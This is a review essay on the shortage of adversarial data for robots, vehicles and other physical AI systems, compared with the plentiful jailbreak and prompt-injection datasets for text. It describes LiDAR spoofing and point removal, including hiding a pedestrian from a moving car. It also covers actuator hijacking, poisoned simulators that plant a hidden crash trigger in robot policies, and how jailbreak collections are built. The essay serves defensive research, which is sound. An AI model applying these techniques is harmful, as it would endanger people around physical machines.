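# The shortage of adversarial data for attacks on robots, vehicles and other physical AI systems

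## What an adversarial record of a physical system contains

A physical AI system, or embodied system, is a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle in which a learned model turns sensor readings into physical action. To make such a model withstand attacks, developers need adversarial records, which are stored examples of attacks that they can use to train the model, test it or build an alarm. These records are plentiful for language models but scarce for physical systems, partly because each one has to contain so much more. It should include the conditions, the attack and its settings, what the system sensed and did, and the outcome.

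### One movement of a robot arm

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran attack experiments on a robot arm with a fairly typical set of parts. It had one camera facing the table, a second on the gripper, and a microphone for spoken instructions. When someone tells the arm to move a block, speech-recognition software turns the speech into text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the text and the camera images and outputs robot movements. Control software translates each movement into commands for the motors in the joints and the gripper. Motors are one kind of actuator, a part that turns a command into force or motion; valves and brakes are others. The arm moves a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

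An attacker can get in at nearly every step. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes three routes through the chain as illustrations, not as a full classification. A false signal aimed at a sensor can make a vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there. An intruder in the middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's programs, can bypass the model and send commands directly to the motors. Poisoned training data or a compromised software update can plant a hidden behaviour in the model that a particular scene triggers long afterwards. An attacker can also exploit timing. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which delays destabilised control systems even though every sensor value was correct.

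### Spoofed sensors, hijacked actuators and misleading simulators

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor report something false by sending it a physical signal or altering what it observes. The usual example involves LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. An attacker's laser can add points where there is no object, so that a car's software detects a vehicle on an empty stretch of road, or it can suppress the echoes from a real vehicle.

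Papers define spoofing differently. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates it from "adversarial attacks", which it describes as altering a model's digital input. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts doctored road signs as adversarial attacks and puts spoofing and jamming under a separate heading, sensor attacks. A sticker on a stop sign can therefore be classed as spoofing or as an adversarial attack, depending on the paper, which complicates counting records. The broad definition above covers both categories.

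Actuation hijacking means changing or replacing the commands that reach motors, valves, brakes or other actuators. A car's control units exchange messages over an internal network, often of a type called CAN. Ma and colleagues describe car-hacking studies in which researchers with access to that network could issue control commands that overrode the driver. The cameras and driving software may work correctly throughout, so a dataset of only sensor readings and model outputs would show nothing wrong until the car had swerved, and it would not show why. To capture a hijack, a record has to include both the command the software issued and the command the actuator received.

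"Sim-to-real exploit" is a much looser term. Developers train many robot policies (learned rules that map sensor readings to actions) in simulators, because practice on real hardware is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the world. A sim-to-real exploit is an attack that works because of that gap, but the term and similar phrases have at least two senses.

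In one kind of attack, the attacker exploits a weakness that the policy acquired in training, without tampering with the simulator or the policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that randomly varying textures, masses and friction during training protects a policy only against conditions within the range of that variation. An adversary can pick a surface, load or lighting that the simulator wrongly treats as safe. For example, if an arm learned to lift parcels in a simulator with no slick, lopsided ones, the attacker only has to hand it one.

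In the other sense, the attacker tampers with the simulator or its data. Simulators keep two shapes for each object, one for drawing it and a cruder one for computing contact. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, altered only the contact shape. In their example, a grip that reliably lifts a beaker in simulation knocks it over on a real bench. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, tampered with the simulator itself. Policies trained in it learned their task as usual, but also learned a hidden response to a preset trigger. At a model intersection, the trigger made a small wheeled robot accelerate and crash.

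Similar wording also appears in work that involves no attacker. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses "simulator exploitation" for a learning algorithm that finds errors in the simulated physics and uses them to earn an artificially high score. A literature search on these terms will therefore return papers on both sabotage and ordinary training failure. Specialists also miss each other's work. Xu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the security side of the sim-to-real gap was unexplored, but Liu and colleagues had devoted a subsection of their survey to it two months earlier.

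### The fields of a record

The simplest record of a hostile prompt contains the text someone typed and a label marking it as something a model should refuse. This record describes the whole attack, since anyone can send the same text to a different model later. A record of an attack that points a laser at a robot arm's camera needs much more information.

| Field | Hostile prompt | Laser aimed at a robot arm's camera |
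|---|---|---|
| Clean scene | Not needed | Table, block, lighting and arm position without the laser |
| Attack and settings | The text | Type of signal, strength, position |
| Sensor model | Not needed | Type of camera and its built-in image processing |
| Raw reading | The text again | The image as it left the camera |
| Action | A reply, which anyone can regenerate | The movement that the model chose and the command that reached the motors |
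| Outcome | A label such as "should refuse" | A dropped block, a collision, the wrong object in the gripper, or no effect |
| Timing | Rarely matters | Start and end of the attack, matched to images and movements |

The record includes the clean scene because robots also fail when they are not under attack. In the hardware trials of Lu and colleagues, one of the four VLAs completed its task in only five of ten attempts without an attack, so a single failure under attack would be weak evidence that the attack caused it. The sensor model matters because many attacks depend on a quirk of the device. One of the team's attacks uses ultrasound to mislead a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. This attack would not work on a camera without a stabiliser, so a record that omits the sensor model could mislead whoever reuses it.

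*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adds simulated LiDAR attacks to real driving recordings, includes much of the information on this list. A flag marks each frame as belonging to a clean or an attacked interval. The recorded settings include the number of false points, whether the phantom vehicle keeps pace with the car or stays in one place, and, for attacks that erase a real vehicle, the width of the sector in which points disappear. A box of eight values gives the target's position, size, heading and type. This box stays empty whenever an erasing attack loses its target or fails to fire. Otherwise, an attack that never happened would count as one that the software had resisted. The benchmark has no field for braking or collision because it scores what the software detects, not how a car drives.

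The same gap between detecting and driving affects attack success rate, the most common summary number in this field. It is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal, and that goal varies a great deal. Zhang and colleagues count a phantom as a success if the software draws a box around it and the volume shared by that box and the phantom's own box is at least 0.7 of the volume the two cover together. They count an erasing attack as a success if no drawn box fits the hidden vehicle that well. Rathbun and colleagues count an attack as a success if the robot takes the action the attacker chose.

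Lu and colleagues measure damage by the fall in the task success rate, the share of attempts in which a robot completes its assigned task. Xu and colleagues measure harm as the loss of task success once the object has its true shape again. They also need task success in the tampered simulator to stay high, because the developer would otherwise discard the policy. A figure of 90 per cent would mean something different in each of these papers. Under the first definition, it would not imply that a car had slowed down.

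### Why the outcome depends on the loop

Ma and colleagues use the standard notation of control theory, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, in which the next state of the robot and its surroundings, $s_{t+1}$, depends on the present state $s_t$ and the present action $a_t$. The sensor reading depends on the state, $o_t = h(s_t)$, and the action depends on the reading, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$, where $\pi$ is the policy. If an attacker uses a laser to falsify $o_t$ for a single moment and the action changes, the next state and the next reading change too, even though the laser is off by then. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, and small errors can grow as they go round it.

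The formula also shows why identical attacks can have different results. Because $f$ depends on the state, a wrong movement above an empty table may do no harm, while the same movement with a full beaker in the gripper causes a spill. Lu and colleagues saw attacked arms let go of objects, collide with their surroundings, grasp the wrong thing and move erratically. To predict which of these a given false image will cause, one would need the image, the arm's position and what the arm was holding.

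An existing recording stops being valid after the first altered action, because the camera would then have been somewhere else and the recording contains no picture from there. ATLAS has this limit, since the car in each recording follows its original route whatever the software under test detects, but it can capture effects that build up over successive frames. Some detection software combines up to 32 frames, so Zhang and colleagues alternate clean and attacked stretches of 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds each, and can observe false points accumulating in the software's memory. Recording how an attack changes steering and braking requires a simulator or a machine that responds. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a closed-loop platform for driving systems, built on the CARLA driving simulator, with a hardware link that passes simulated control commands to real vehicles.

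### Data for training, testing and detection

One attack can yield data for three purposes, and each purpose calls for different labels.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct responses. For a robot arm, the correct response is the movement it should have made despite the false image. A demonstration recorded under clean conditions can supply that movement if the attack changes only the image and the block has not moved. Lu and colleagues trained their VLAs on a mixture with 30% attacked data, choosing the type and strength of camera attack at random.

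Test data needs a stated goal, a way to score performance, and separation from the training data, because otherwise a system may score well by memorizing. It does not need to include the ideal movement at every instant. Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS for testing, using the validation portion of the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings.

An attack detector has to determine whether an attack is happening now. Each moment in its data needs a label, and the data must include long stretches of ordinary operation, some of it in bad weather, because operators soon ignore an alarm that sounds whenever it rains. Processing delays, command logs and other data besides images may also help reveal an attack. Wrong labels are harmful here too. Liu and colleagues warn that if an attack alters a robot's action, the robot's logs and memory may record the result as ordinary experience.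 A developer who later trains on those logs would unknowingly train on attack data.

### Attacks and natural faults

Rain, glare, worn parts and electrical noise also corrupt readings, without anyone intending it. Engineers traditionally treat random faults as a safety problem and deliberate attacks as a security problem. Feng and colleagues observe that in embodied AI the consequences are often the same, since a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception error. In those cases the reading doesn't show whether there was an attack, so whoever produced the data has to label it. Xing and colleagues' division of failures into external and internal causes can't replace that label, because it counts both changing surroundings and attackers as external.

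Fault data is still a poor substitute for attack data. Zhang and colleagues name three existing benchmarks, KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, that test LiDAR software mainly against weather, sensor noise and lost beams. Their own erasing attack, when it fires, removes 90 to 100 per cent of the points in a sector centred on a chosen vehicle, and it follows that vehicle from frame to frame. Rain does not target a vehicle in this way, and an attacker can also pick the worst moment, watch the result and try something else. Good performance in simulated rain is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack, and an inventory that counted these benchmarks as attack data would understate the shortage.

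## How much attack data is public, and why physical systems have less

Several public collections of attacks on language models contain more than 100,000 items each. Collections for robots tend to have between about a hundred and a few thousand. One LiDAR benchmark is larger than any of these, but its developers added the attacks in software. The totals count different things, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between text and robots. There is still a shortage, but some of the usual explanations for it have much better evidence than others.

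### An inventory

Most collections of text attacks contain jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection puts an attacker's instructions into material the model is processing. The injection is indirect if those instructions are in an email, web page or file that the model reads for its user.

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of the Jailbreak*, made 114,000 jailbreaks by applying 912 rewriting strategies to 125 harmful requests. They took the strategies from an older collection, WildJailbreak, and give its size as 262,000. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, gives the same figure for pairs of a prompt and a response, and not all of the prompts are attacks. Only one of the collection's four parts contains jailbreaks. Another contains undisguised harmful requests,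 and the other two contain harmless prompts, so that a model trained on the collection doesn't learn to refuse everything that resembles a harmful request.

Competitions are another source of attack data. At a 2024 contest run by SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, teams built defences to protect a secret and then tried to extract other teams' secrets. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) presents the resulting dataset of more than 137,000 conversations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to mislead AI agents through material the agents were reading. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the organisers published 95. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes ART, a benchmark of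 4,700 attacks from an earlier contest. Its developers intend to keep the benchmark private.

The largest entry for physical systems is ATLAS, the driving benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, with over 460,000 simulated point clouds. ANNIE, an attack set for robots controlled by vision and language models, has over 2,400 sequences. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,957 combinations of task and scene, with written instructions placed in the surroundings of simulated robots, for example on a wall. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced RJB-Instructions, a set with 90 images.

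| Collection | Year | One item | Number of items | Real or simulated | Attack types | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 2024 | Prompt and response | 262,000 | Machine-written, using tactics from real users | Harmful requests, plain and disguised, plus harmless prompts | Yes |
| SaTML contest | 2024 | Conversation | Over 137,000 | Real attempts | Extracting a secret | Yes |
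| ART | 2025 | Selected attack | 4,700 | Real attempts | Prompt injection | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 2026 | Attempt | 271,588 | Real attempts | Indirect prompt injection | 95 attacks |
| Hossain and colleagues | 2026 | Prompt | 114,000 | Machine-written | Jailbreaks | Yes |
| ATLAS | 2026 | LiDAR point cloud | Over 460,000 | Real drives, simulated attacks | Phantom and erased vehicles | – |
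| ANNIE | 2025 | Sequence of images and movements | Over 2,400 | – | Altered camera images | – |
| Shawshank tests | 2025 | Task in a scene | 3,957 | Simulated | Written instructions in the scene | Software |
| RJB-Instructions | 2026 | Image with a harmful and a harmless goal | 90 | Generated images | Harmful instructions | Yes |

Researchers are studying attacks on robots, but much of this work has not produced shared data. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar systems up to 15 August 2026, 30 of them from that year. Yeke and colleagues write that earlier studies of robot jailbreaks relied on small, ad hoc datasets. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large general-purpose models, found that most studies had their own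 test setups and that the field had no shared benchmark. Part of the shortage therefore exists because researchers don't pool the data they already produce.

### What the totals count

A LiDAR frame covers much less time than a robot trial. ATLAS has 460,000 frames, which at about ten frames per second is less than 13 hours of driving. Each minute of driving counts as 600 items, although neighbouring frames show almost the same street. Roughly half the frames contain no attack if the total includes the clean stretches as well as the attacked ones. A robot trial might last several minutes and produce thousands of camera images, but a researcher would usually count it as one item.

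Totals for text attacks also depend on the unit counted. Dziemian and colleagues distinguish between an attempt, in which a participant tries an attack and sees the reply, and a submission, in which the participant asks for a verdict. Their contest produced 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Any of these could serve as the size of the dataset, and the largest is about 31 times the smallest. Failed attempts have some uses, such as training a detector to recognize hostile text, but they don't show how to break a model.

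Reported sizes for WildJailbreak vary even more widely. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes it as over 50,000 harmful queries and over 13,000 jailbreak tactics. WildJailbreak's developers found 105,438 uses of tactics in real users' prompts and grouped them into 5,688 distinct clusters. Hossain and colleagues used 912 strategies from the same collection.

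Many items in text benchmarks are not attacks. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from a security vendor, tests attack detectors on nine benchmarks and gives the share of harmful items in each. Of the 38,681 items in the nine benchmarks, 10,158 (about 26 per cent) are harmful. ToxicChat has 10,165 items, but only 204 are harmful. Four of the benchmarks have no harmful items because they are meant to check whether a detector raises false alarms. Counting harmless items as attacks would make attack data for text look far more plentiful than it is.

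No single conversion rate between these units suits every purpose. 600 frames from one minute of driving may be useful for training a LiDAR detector, because each has slightly different geometry, but that minute supplies perhaps one independent observation for estimating how often a car brakes for a phantom object.

### Time and cost per trial

The most common explanation for the shortage is that physical attacks are harder to carry out. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, reviewed 94 attacks and wrote that most research still concerned digital ones. They attributed this to objects deforming, light changing and the limitations of cameras. This is an informed judgement, but they didn't measure the hours or money that physical attacks take.

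Dziemian and colleagues' three-week contest gives a rough price for text attacks. Its $40,000 prize pool works out at about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per successful attack. The true cost was higher, since these figures leave out computing, staff and participants' unpaid time, but hundreds of people could work at once from their own computers.

A robot laboratory can't easily do the same. Suppose it wants to test 8 attacks at 3 strengths against 5 sensor models in 10 scenes, and to repeat each combination 10 times. It would need

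$$8 \times 3 \times 5 \times 10 \times 10 = 12{,}000 \text{ trials}.$$

If each trial took five minutes, the whole set would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks of 40 hours on one robot. The five minutes would have to cover resetting the scene, preparing the attack, running the task and checking that the recording worked. That time and the numbers of scenes and sensor models are illustrative assumptions. Clean trials for comparison, with the same sensors, scenes and repeats, would add 500 trials and about 42 hours. Testing everything under three kinds of lighting would triple the total.

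Even ten repeats per combination give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If a robot fails in five of ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from roughly 24 to 76 per cent. Around 100 repeats would narrow this to about 10 percentage points on either side. To get that precision for each combination separately, the laboratory would need 120,000 trials and 10,000 hours.

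Engineers don't need to run every combination. They often choose a smaller set in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Here, 80 combinations would be enough, because 8 attacks and 10 scenes already make 80 pairs, and the sensors and strengths can vary among them. Repeating each combination ten times would mean 800 trials and take about 67 hours. But the smaller set could miss an attack that works only on one sensor model at one strength, which is a real concern when attacks depend on quirks of a device.

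Robot data is slow to collect even without attacks. DROID, a public dataset from 2024, contains about 76,000 demonstrations of robot arms at work, or 350 hours, and took about 50 people a year to collect. An average demonstration lasts only about 17 seconds, so much of the work must have gone into moving equipment, arranging scenes and other preparation. Collecting attack data would also require setting up and calibrating the attacks.

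Time per trial is therefore a strong explanation, but the evidence for it comes from arithmetic and from ordinary data collection. The explanation would be much easier to judge if laboratories published the hours and staff each attack dataset required and the parts damaged in making it.

### Damage and differences between devices

Li, Kang and colleagues write that they ran their experiments in a simulated, sandboxed environment because their malicious instructions could cause real damage in the physical world. This is direct evidence that the risk of damage affected what one team recorded.

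Some researchers test attacks on real robots despite the danger. The appendix of Liu, Guo and colleagues lists a real robot among the test environments for at least 16 of the 58 attack studies, and only simulation for 22. Some of the others used physical scenes, networked systems or offline tests. Researchers may choose simulation for convenience as well as safety, so we can't assume that danger prevented hardware trials in all 22.

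For high-risk tests on real robots, Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. These precautions make the tests possible but can change the results. A slow arm might have time to correct a mistake that would cause a collision at full speed. If the emergency stop ends the trial, the record won't show what would have happened next. A dataset collected this way could therefore understate physical harm, even if it accurately recorded the attack and the robot's first response.

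Differences between devices also make attack data harder to collect. Some attacks, such as the ultrasound attack on image stabilisers, depend on a quirk of one device, so a team that changes cameras may have to repeat its trials, or even redesign the attack first. Gong and colleagues write that even when studies include real hardware, it is unclear whether their findings apply to other robot bodies, sensors, controllers and surroundings.

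Text attacks transfer between targets more easily than physical ones, though imperfectly. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but the 95 published attacks had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on none of the closed models. The organisers plan quarterly updates because fixed collections of attacks soon become obsolete. Still, a developer can automatically run thousands of old prompts against a new model, whereas testing a new camera requires either mounting it and repeating the attack or having a simulation that reproduces the camera's particular behaviour.

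There is good evidence that attacks depend on particular devices, but it is less clear how much this reduces the amount of public data. It might discourage researchers from releasing recordings that others can't reuse, but it might also lead them to record more devices. The clearest effect is that existing data is less useful, since a thousand trials with one camera may be of little use to someone with a different camera.

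### Radio law

Some attacks require a radio transmitter to spoof or jam (drown out) the signals used for satellite navigation, radar and wireless control. In the United States, the Communications Act requires authorisation to transmit and forbids wilful interference with authorised radio communications. The Federal Communications Commission treats private use of jammers as illegal, with no general exemption for businesses, classrooms or homes. A university laboratory therefore can't simply jam satellite navigation in its car park to record how a drone responds.

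Researchers can get around this by getting permission, using a suitable shielded facility, or feeding the false signal into a receiver through a cable. The cable prevents interference with other people's equipment, but it also bypasses the antenna and the reflections from nearby buildings. The resulting data may be good enough for studying the receiver but still omit much of what would happen outdoors.

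Radio law can explain only part of the shortage. It does not restrict misleading stickers, projected sentences or ultrasonic sounds the way it restricts radio transmissions. Lasers fall under separate eye-safety rules, which concern exposure to the beam. Of the 58 studies covered by Liu, Guo and colleagues, 29 involve attacks on perception and sensors, and many of these use printed patches or other visual changes. The legal limits are well documented and should have the greatest effect on satellite navigation and radar, but they do not explain the small number of camera records.

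### Withheld data

Attack data can help both defenders and attackers. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of their 8,648 successful attacks, or about 1.1 per cent. They also selected 2,679 attacks for a benchmark and offer to run evaluations on it, but most of the attack texts are not public. Participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received the full data.

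This is the best evidence in the inventory that attack data is being withheld, and it comes from the field with the most data. Secrecy can also protect a test, as well as potential victims. ART's developers keep their benchmark private because they want to maintain a leaderboard with up-to-date attacks, and because model developers could more easily train on a public test set.

In the robot examples, by contrast, Yeke and colleagues released their datasets, code and stored jailbreaks, and Li, Kang and colleagues released the software that generates their attacks. But both sets of attacks consist of instructions and scenes, which are less sensitive than the exact settings for disabling a commercial vehicle's sensor.

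Withholding may still plausibly affect physical data more severely. A company can update a chatbot for all its users within hours. If an attack depends on a flaw in a camera or a LiDAR unit, the maker may have to replace parts in vehicles that people already own, and a published attack method could remain useful for years. A team might reasonably describe the flaw and keep its recordings private. This is a reason for caution about release, but it isn't evidence of how many physical datasets teams have withheld. Withheld data would also be hard to count, because some teams may never announce that they have it.

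Partial release might solve some of the problem for defenders. A team could publish clean recordings, outcomes and processed sensor readings while restricting access to the attack signal's settings. The published data would help people compare failures or train some kinds of detector. It would be less useful to anyone trying to repeat the attack on different hardware, who would need the missing settings most.

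### Attacks that arrive without an experiment

Language-model researchers can collect attacks from chat logs, a source with no close equivalent in robotics. Millions of people use chatbots, and some try to break the rules. The WildJailbreak project collected such attempts from two public sets of logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

The researchers started with conversations that an automatic moderation system had flagged as harmful. They gave the users' prompts to a model with only light safety training and kept the about 16,850 that produced harmful replies. They read around 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then searched the full set for these tactics and for new ones. The researchers grouped similar descriptions of tactics into 5,688 clusters.

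No one had told the users to attack the models, and the researchers didn't have to pay them. The logs already contained the exact text each person had typed, so the researchers' main work was sorting and labelling it.

A robot's owner may have logs too, but they are harder to use. Gong and colleagues write that update histories, deployment logs and records of what a robot's software did may be incomplete, inaccessible or sensitive. Recordings from a home robot can show the people who live there. After an accident, investigators may be unable to tell which component failed, let alone whether someone caused the failure deliberately. Attackers also have fewer opportunities, because many physical attacks require being near the machine, whereas anyone with an internet connection can try to trick a chatbot.

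Text researchers obtained thousands of attacks from ordinary use, and Gong and colleagues identify specific obstacles to doing the same with robots. These obstacles explain much of the difference in the supply of attack data. There are also few public records of real attacks on deployed machines. Such attacks may be rare, operators may not notice them, or companies may not report them, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

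### The scarcity of ordinary robot data

Robotics lacks ordinary data as well as attack data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and he called the difference from robotics a "100,000-year data gap". The comparison is rough, because a second of reading and a second of robot video contain very different amounts and kinds of information, but robotics did lack an equivalent of the internet's ready-made text.

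Public robot datasets have still grown. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration between many laboratories, pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Companies have collected more in private. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI reported training a model on 270,000 hours of robot manipulation data. That equals about 31 years of continuous recording, which is a lot for robotics but a tiny fraction of Goldberg's figure.

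Researchers can build attack data from ordinary data. ATLAS has so many frames because Zhang and colleagues could add attacks to existing driving recordings. Yeke and colleagues took 100 images from each of five existing datasets, including DROID and a driving collection from NVIDIA, and used a language model to write a harmful and a harmless goal for each image. In both cases, someone else had already paid for the cars, robots and cameras. The large attack total for driving fits the idea that fields with more ordinary data also have more attack data, although one benchmark is not enough to prove it.

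However, a lack of ordinary data can explain at most part of the shortage. Open X-Embodiment has a million recordings, more than 400 times the number of sequences in ANNIE. If ordinary recordings were the only limit, researchers could have produced far more attacked versions of them.

Once an attack changes what a robot does, a recording made without the attack no longer shows what would happen next. More recordings of normal operation would therefore help most with attacks on perception, and would do less to supply records of damaged objects, overridden motors or collisions.

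### Repetition in text data

The comparison may overstate how much more attack data exists for text, because large text collections can be very repetitive. The set of 114,000 jailbreaks, for example, contains only 125 distinct harmful requests, each in 912 versions. RJB-Instructions has 90 harmful goals. The text set is more than 1,200 times as large when counting prompts and images, but only about 1.4 times as large when counting distinct harmful goals.

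Developers can partly choose how many items a text dataset contains. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* notes that the software behind WildJailbreak combines queries and tactics at random. Even with only one tactic per prompt, 50,000 queries and 13,000 tactics give 650 million possible pairs. A developer could generate a much larger dataset over a weekend without discovering a new way to attack a model. Simulation allows something similar for physical systems, which is one reason ATLAS can be as large as the text datasets, but hardware trials are harder to scale up.

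The developers of WildJailbreak tested directly whether successful attack methods also produce variety. They gave each method 30 tries per harmful request and recorded how often it found at least one distinct successful attack, at least two, and so on up to five. They counted two attacks as distinct if a measure of textual similarity between them was below 0.75. Their score is the average of the five success rates:

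$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ASR}_{i},$$

where $\text{ASR}_i$ is the percentage of requests for which the method found $i$ distinct attacks. A method that always finds one attack but never a second would score 20, since only the first of the five terms would be 100.

An older method, AutoDAN, came very close to this pattern. It succeeded on 89.3 per cent of requests against Vicuna, a small open model, when one success per request was enough, but it scored only 19.4 for variety. The researchers' own method, WildTeaming, had a similar success rate of 93.1 per cent but scored 88.1 for variety. Datasets from these two methods could contain the same number of successful attacks but differ greatly in what they cover. The models in this experiment are now old, but the distinction between success and variety doesn't depend on them.

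A large dataset can be useful even if many of its attacks are repeats. In training experiments, *WildTeaming at Scale* found that more safety data gradually made models better at handling both plain and disguised harmful requests. Rephrased attacks can teach a model to recognise the same intention in different wording. Robot data probably needs repetition even more, because trials vary with small changes in lighting, position and timing. But repeats are not evidence that a dataset contains many kinds of attack.

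Text also keeps a considerable advantage after duplicates are removed. The 5,688 clusters of tactics are far fewer than 262,000 items, but they came from many people trying many approaches. Some clusters may still overlap, and their number depends on the similarity threshold the researchers chose. Even so, a list of physical attacks with comparable variety and a recorded example of each would be hard to assemble.

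Attack coverage, the share of attacks feasible against a real system that a dataset represents, matters most to a defender. Neither field can calculate it exactly, since nobody has a complete list of feasible attacks, but studies of robots show where the gaps are likely to be. Liu, Guo and colleagues divide a robot into twelve places where an attacker could interfere, and a single study can count towards several of them. Sensors appear in 29 of the 58 studies, as do the interfaces through which a model issues actions. Middleware and networks appear in 6, execution control in 5 and long-term memory in 2. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not which attacks are most likely. A large new collection of altered camera images could multiply the number of public records and still add nothing on forged motor commands.

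## Sensor attacks recorded with real hardware

Researchers have attacked sensors more often than most other parts of physical AI systems. Laboratories have fooled commercial LiDAR units, microphones and motion sensors, and one team hid a pedestrian from a car approaching at 60 km/h. But the LiDAR teams mostly released videos or code, and they released point clouds for only one of the four main studies below. Recordings of attacks on satellite navigation are easier to find, because researchers have shared recordings of spoofed signals since 2012.

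### Adding and removing LiDAR points

A LiDAR unit turns the delay of each laser echo into a distance:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the delay. The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds puts the object at 15 m.

A simple lidar unit treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo. An attacker can therefore add a false point by sending a pulse at the right moment, or a whole false wall or vehicle by timing many pulses to the unit's sweep. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 m, so the attacker has to know where the unit is pointing at each moment.

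Removing points can take less precision. One method still relies on timing and moves an object's points far away or so close that the unit discards them. High-frequency removal floods the unit with rapid pulses that overpower the real echoes. It needs no timing and leaves scattered noise where the object was.

Newer LiDAR units often have features that interfere with these attacks. Timing randomisation varies when the unit fires, which defeats attacks that depend on timing. Pulse fingerprinting varies the gap between paired pulses, and the unit rejects echoes with the wrong gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDAR units from disturbing each other, but the features also provide some security, so results from older units may not apply to newer ones. *WIP: Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) pointed out that earlier work on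 fooling object detection with lasers had covered only one model, the VLP-16.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) tested whether laser attacks work at ordinary driving speeds. In the eight earlier physical studies it lists, the fastest target moved at 5 km/h and the longest attack distance was 15 m.

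The team rented a private road and set up a device beside it that tracks an approaching LiDAR unit and keeps a laser pointed at it. A pedestrian stood 10 m from the device, outside the driving lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR unit on its roof towards the pedestrian at six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The attack succeeded if detection software failed to find the pedestrian. The attack started from about 110 m, but the success rates cover only the last 70 m before the pedestrian because the car was still accelerating before that.

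High-frequency removal worked very well on one unit, the Livox Horizon. At 60 km/h, it succeeded every time when the car was more than 30 m from the pedestrian, and 96 per cent of the time between 20 and 30 m. The team gives the braking distance at that speed as 20 m, excluding the driver's reaction time. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 m, so the attack almost certainly caused the failures at those distances.

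The results for the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h, the team's modified removal attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time between 20 and 30 m, but the software missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time at that distance in clean runs. In the last 10 m, the attack succeeded 27 per cent of the time, while the software missed the pedestrian 68 per cent of the time in clean runs. Taken literally, these figures mean the attack made the pedestrian easier to detect, but there may have been too few frames for a reliable figure, or the success rate may not be a simple count of missed detections. The convincing evidence for this unit comes from beyond 50 m, where the software always found the pedestrian in clean runs and never did under attack.

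The number of frames is a limitation. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so at ten frames per second, a common rate for LiDAR, four runs would give about 24 frames for each 10 m stretch. Frames from the same run share an aim, weather and stretch of road, so counting runs is safer than counting frames. Even if an attack worked throughout all four runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would extend down to about 40 per cent. Speed made little difference to the results, so it seems reasonable to pool the six speeds. If all 24 pooled runs succeeded, the lower limit would be about 86 per cent.

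Sato and colleagues also added a phantom wall in front of a car fitted with a third unit, the Velodyne VLP-32c. This older unit has a predictable scan pattern, which the attack requires. With the car moving at 60 km/h, the unit recorded an average of 1,016 false points when the car was 20 to 30 m from the wall, but 248 at 50 to 60 m.

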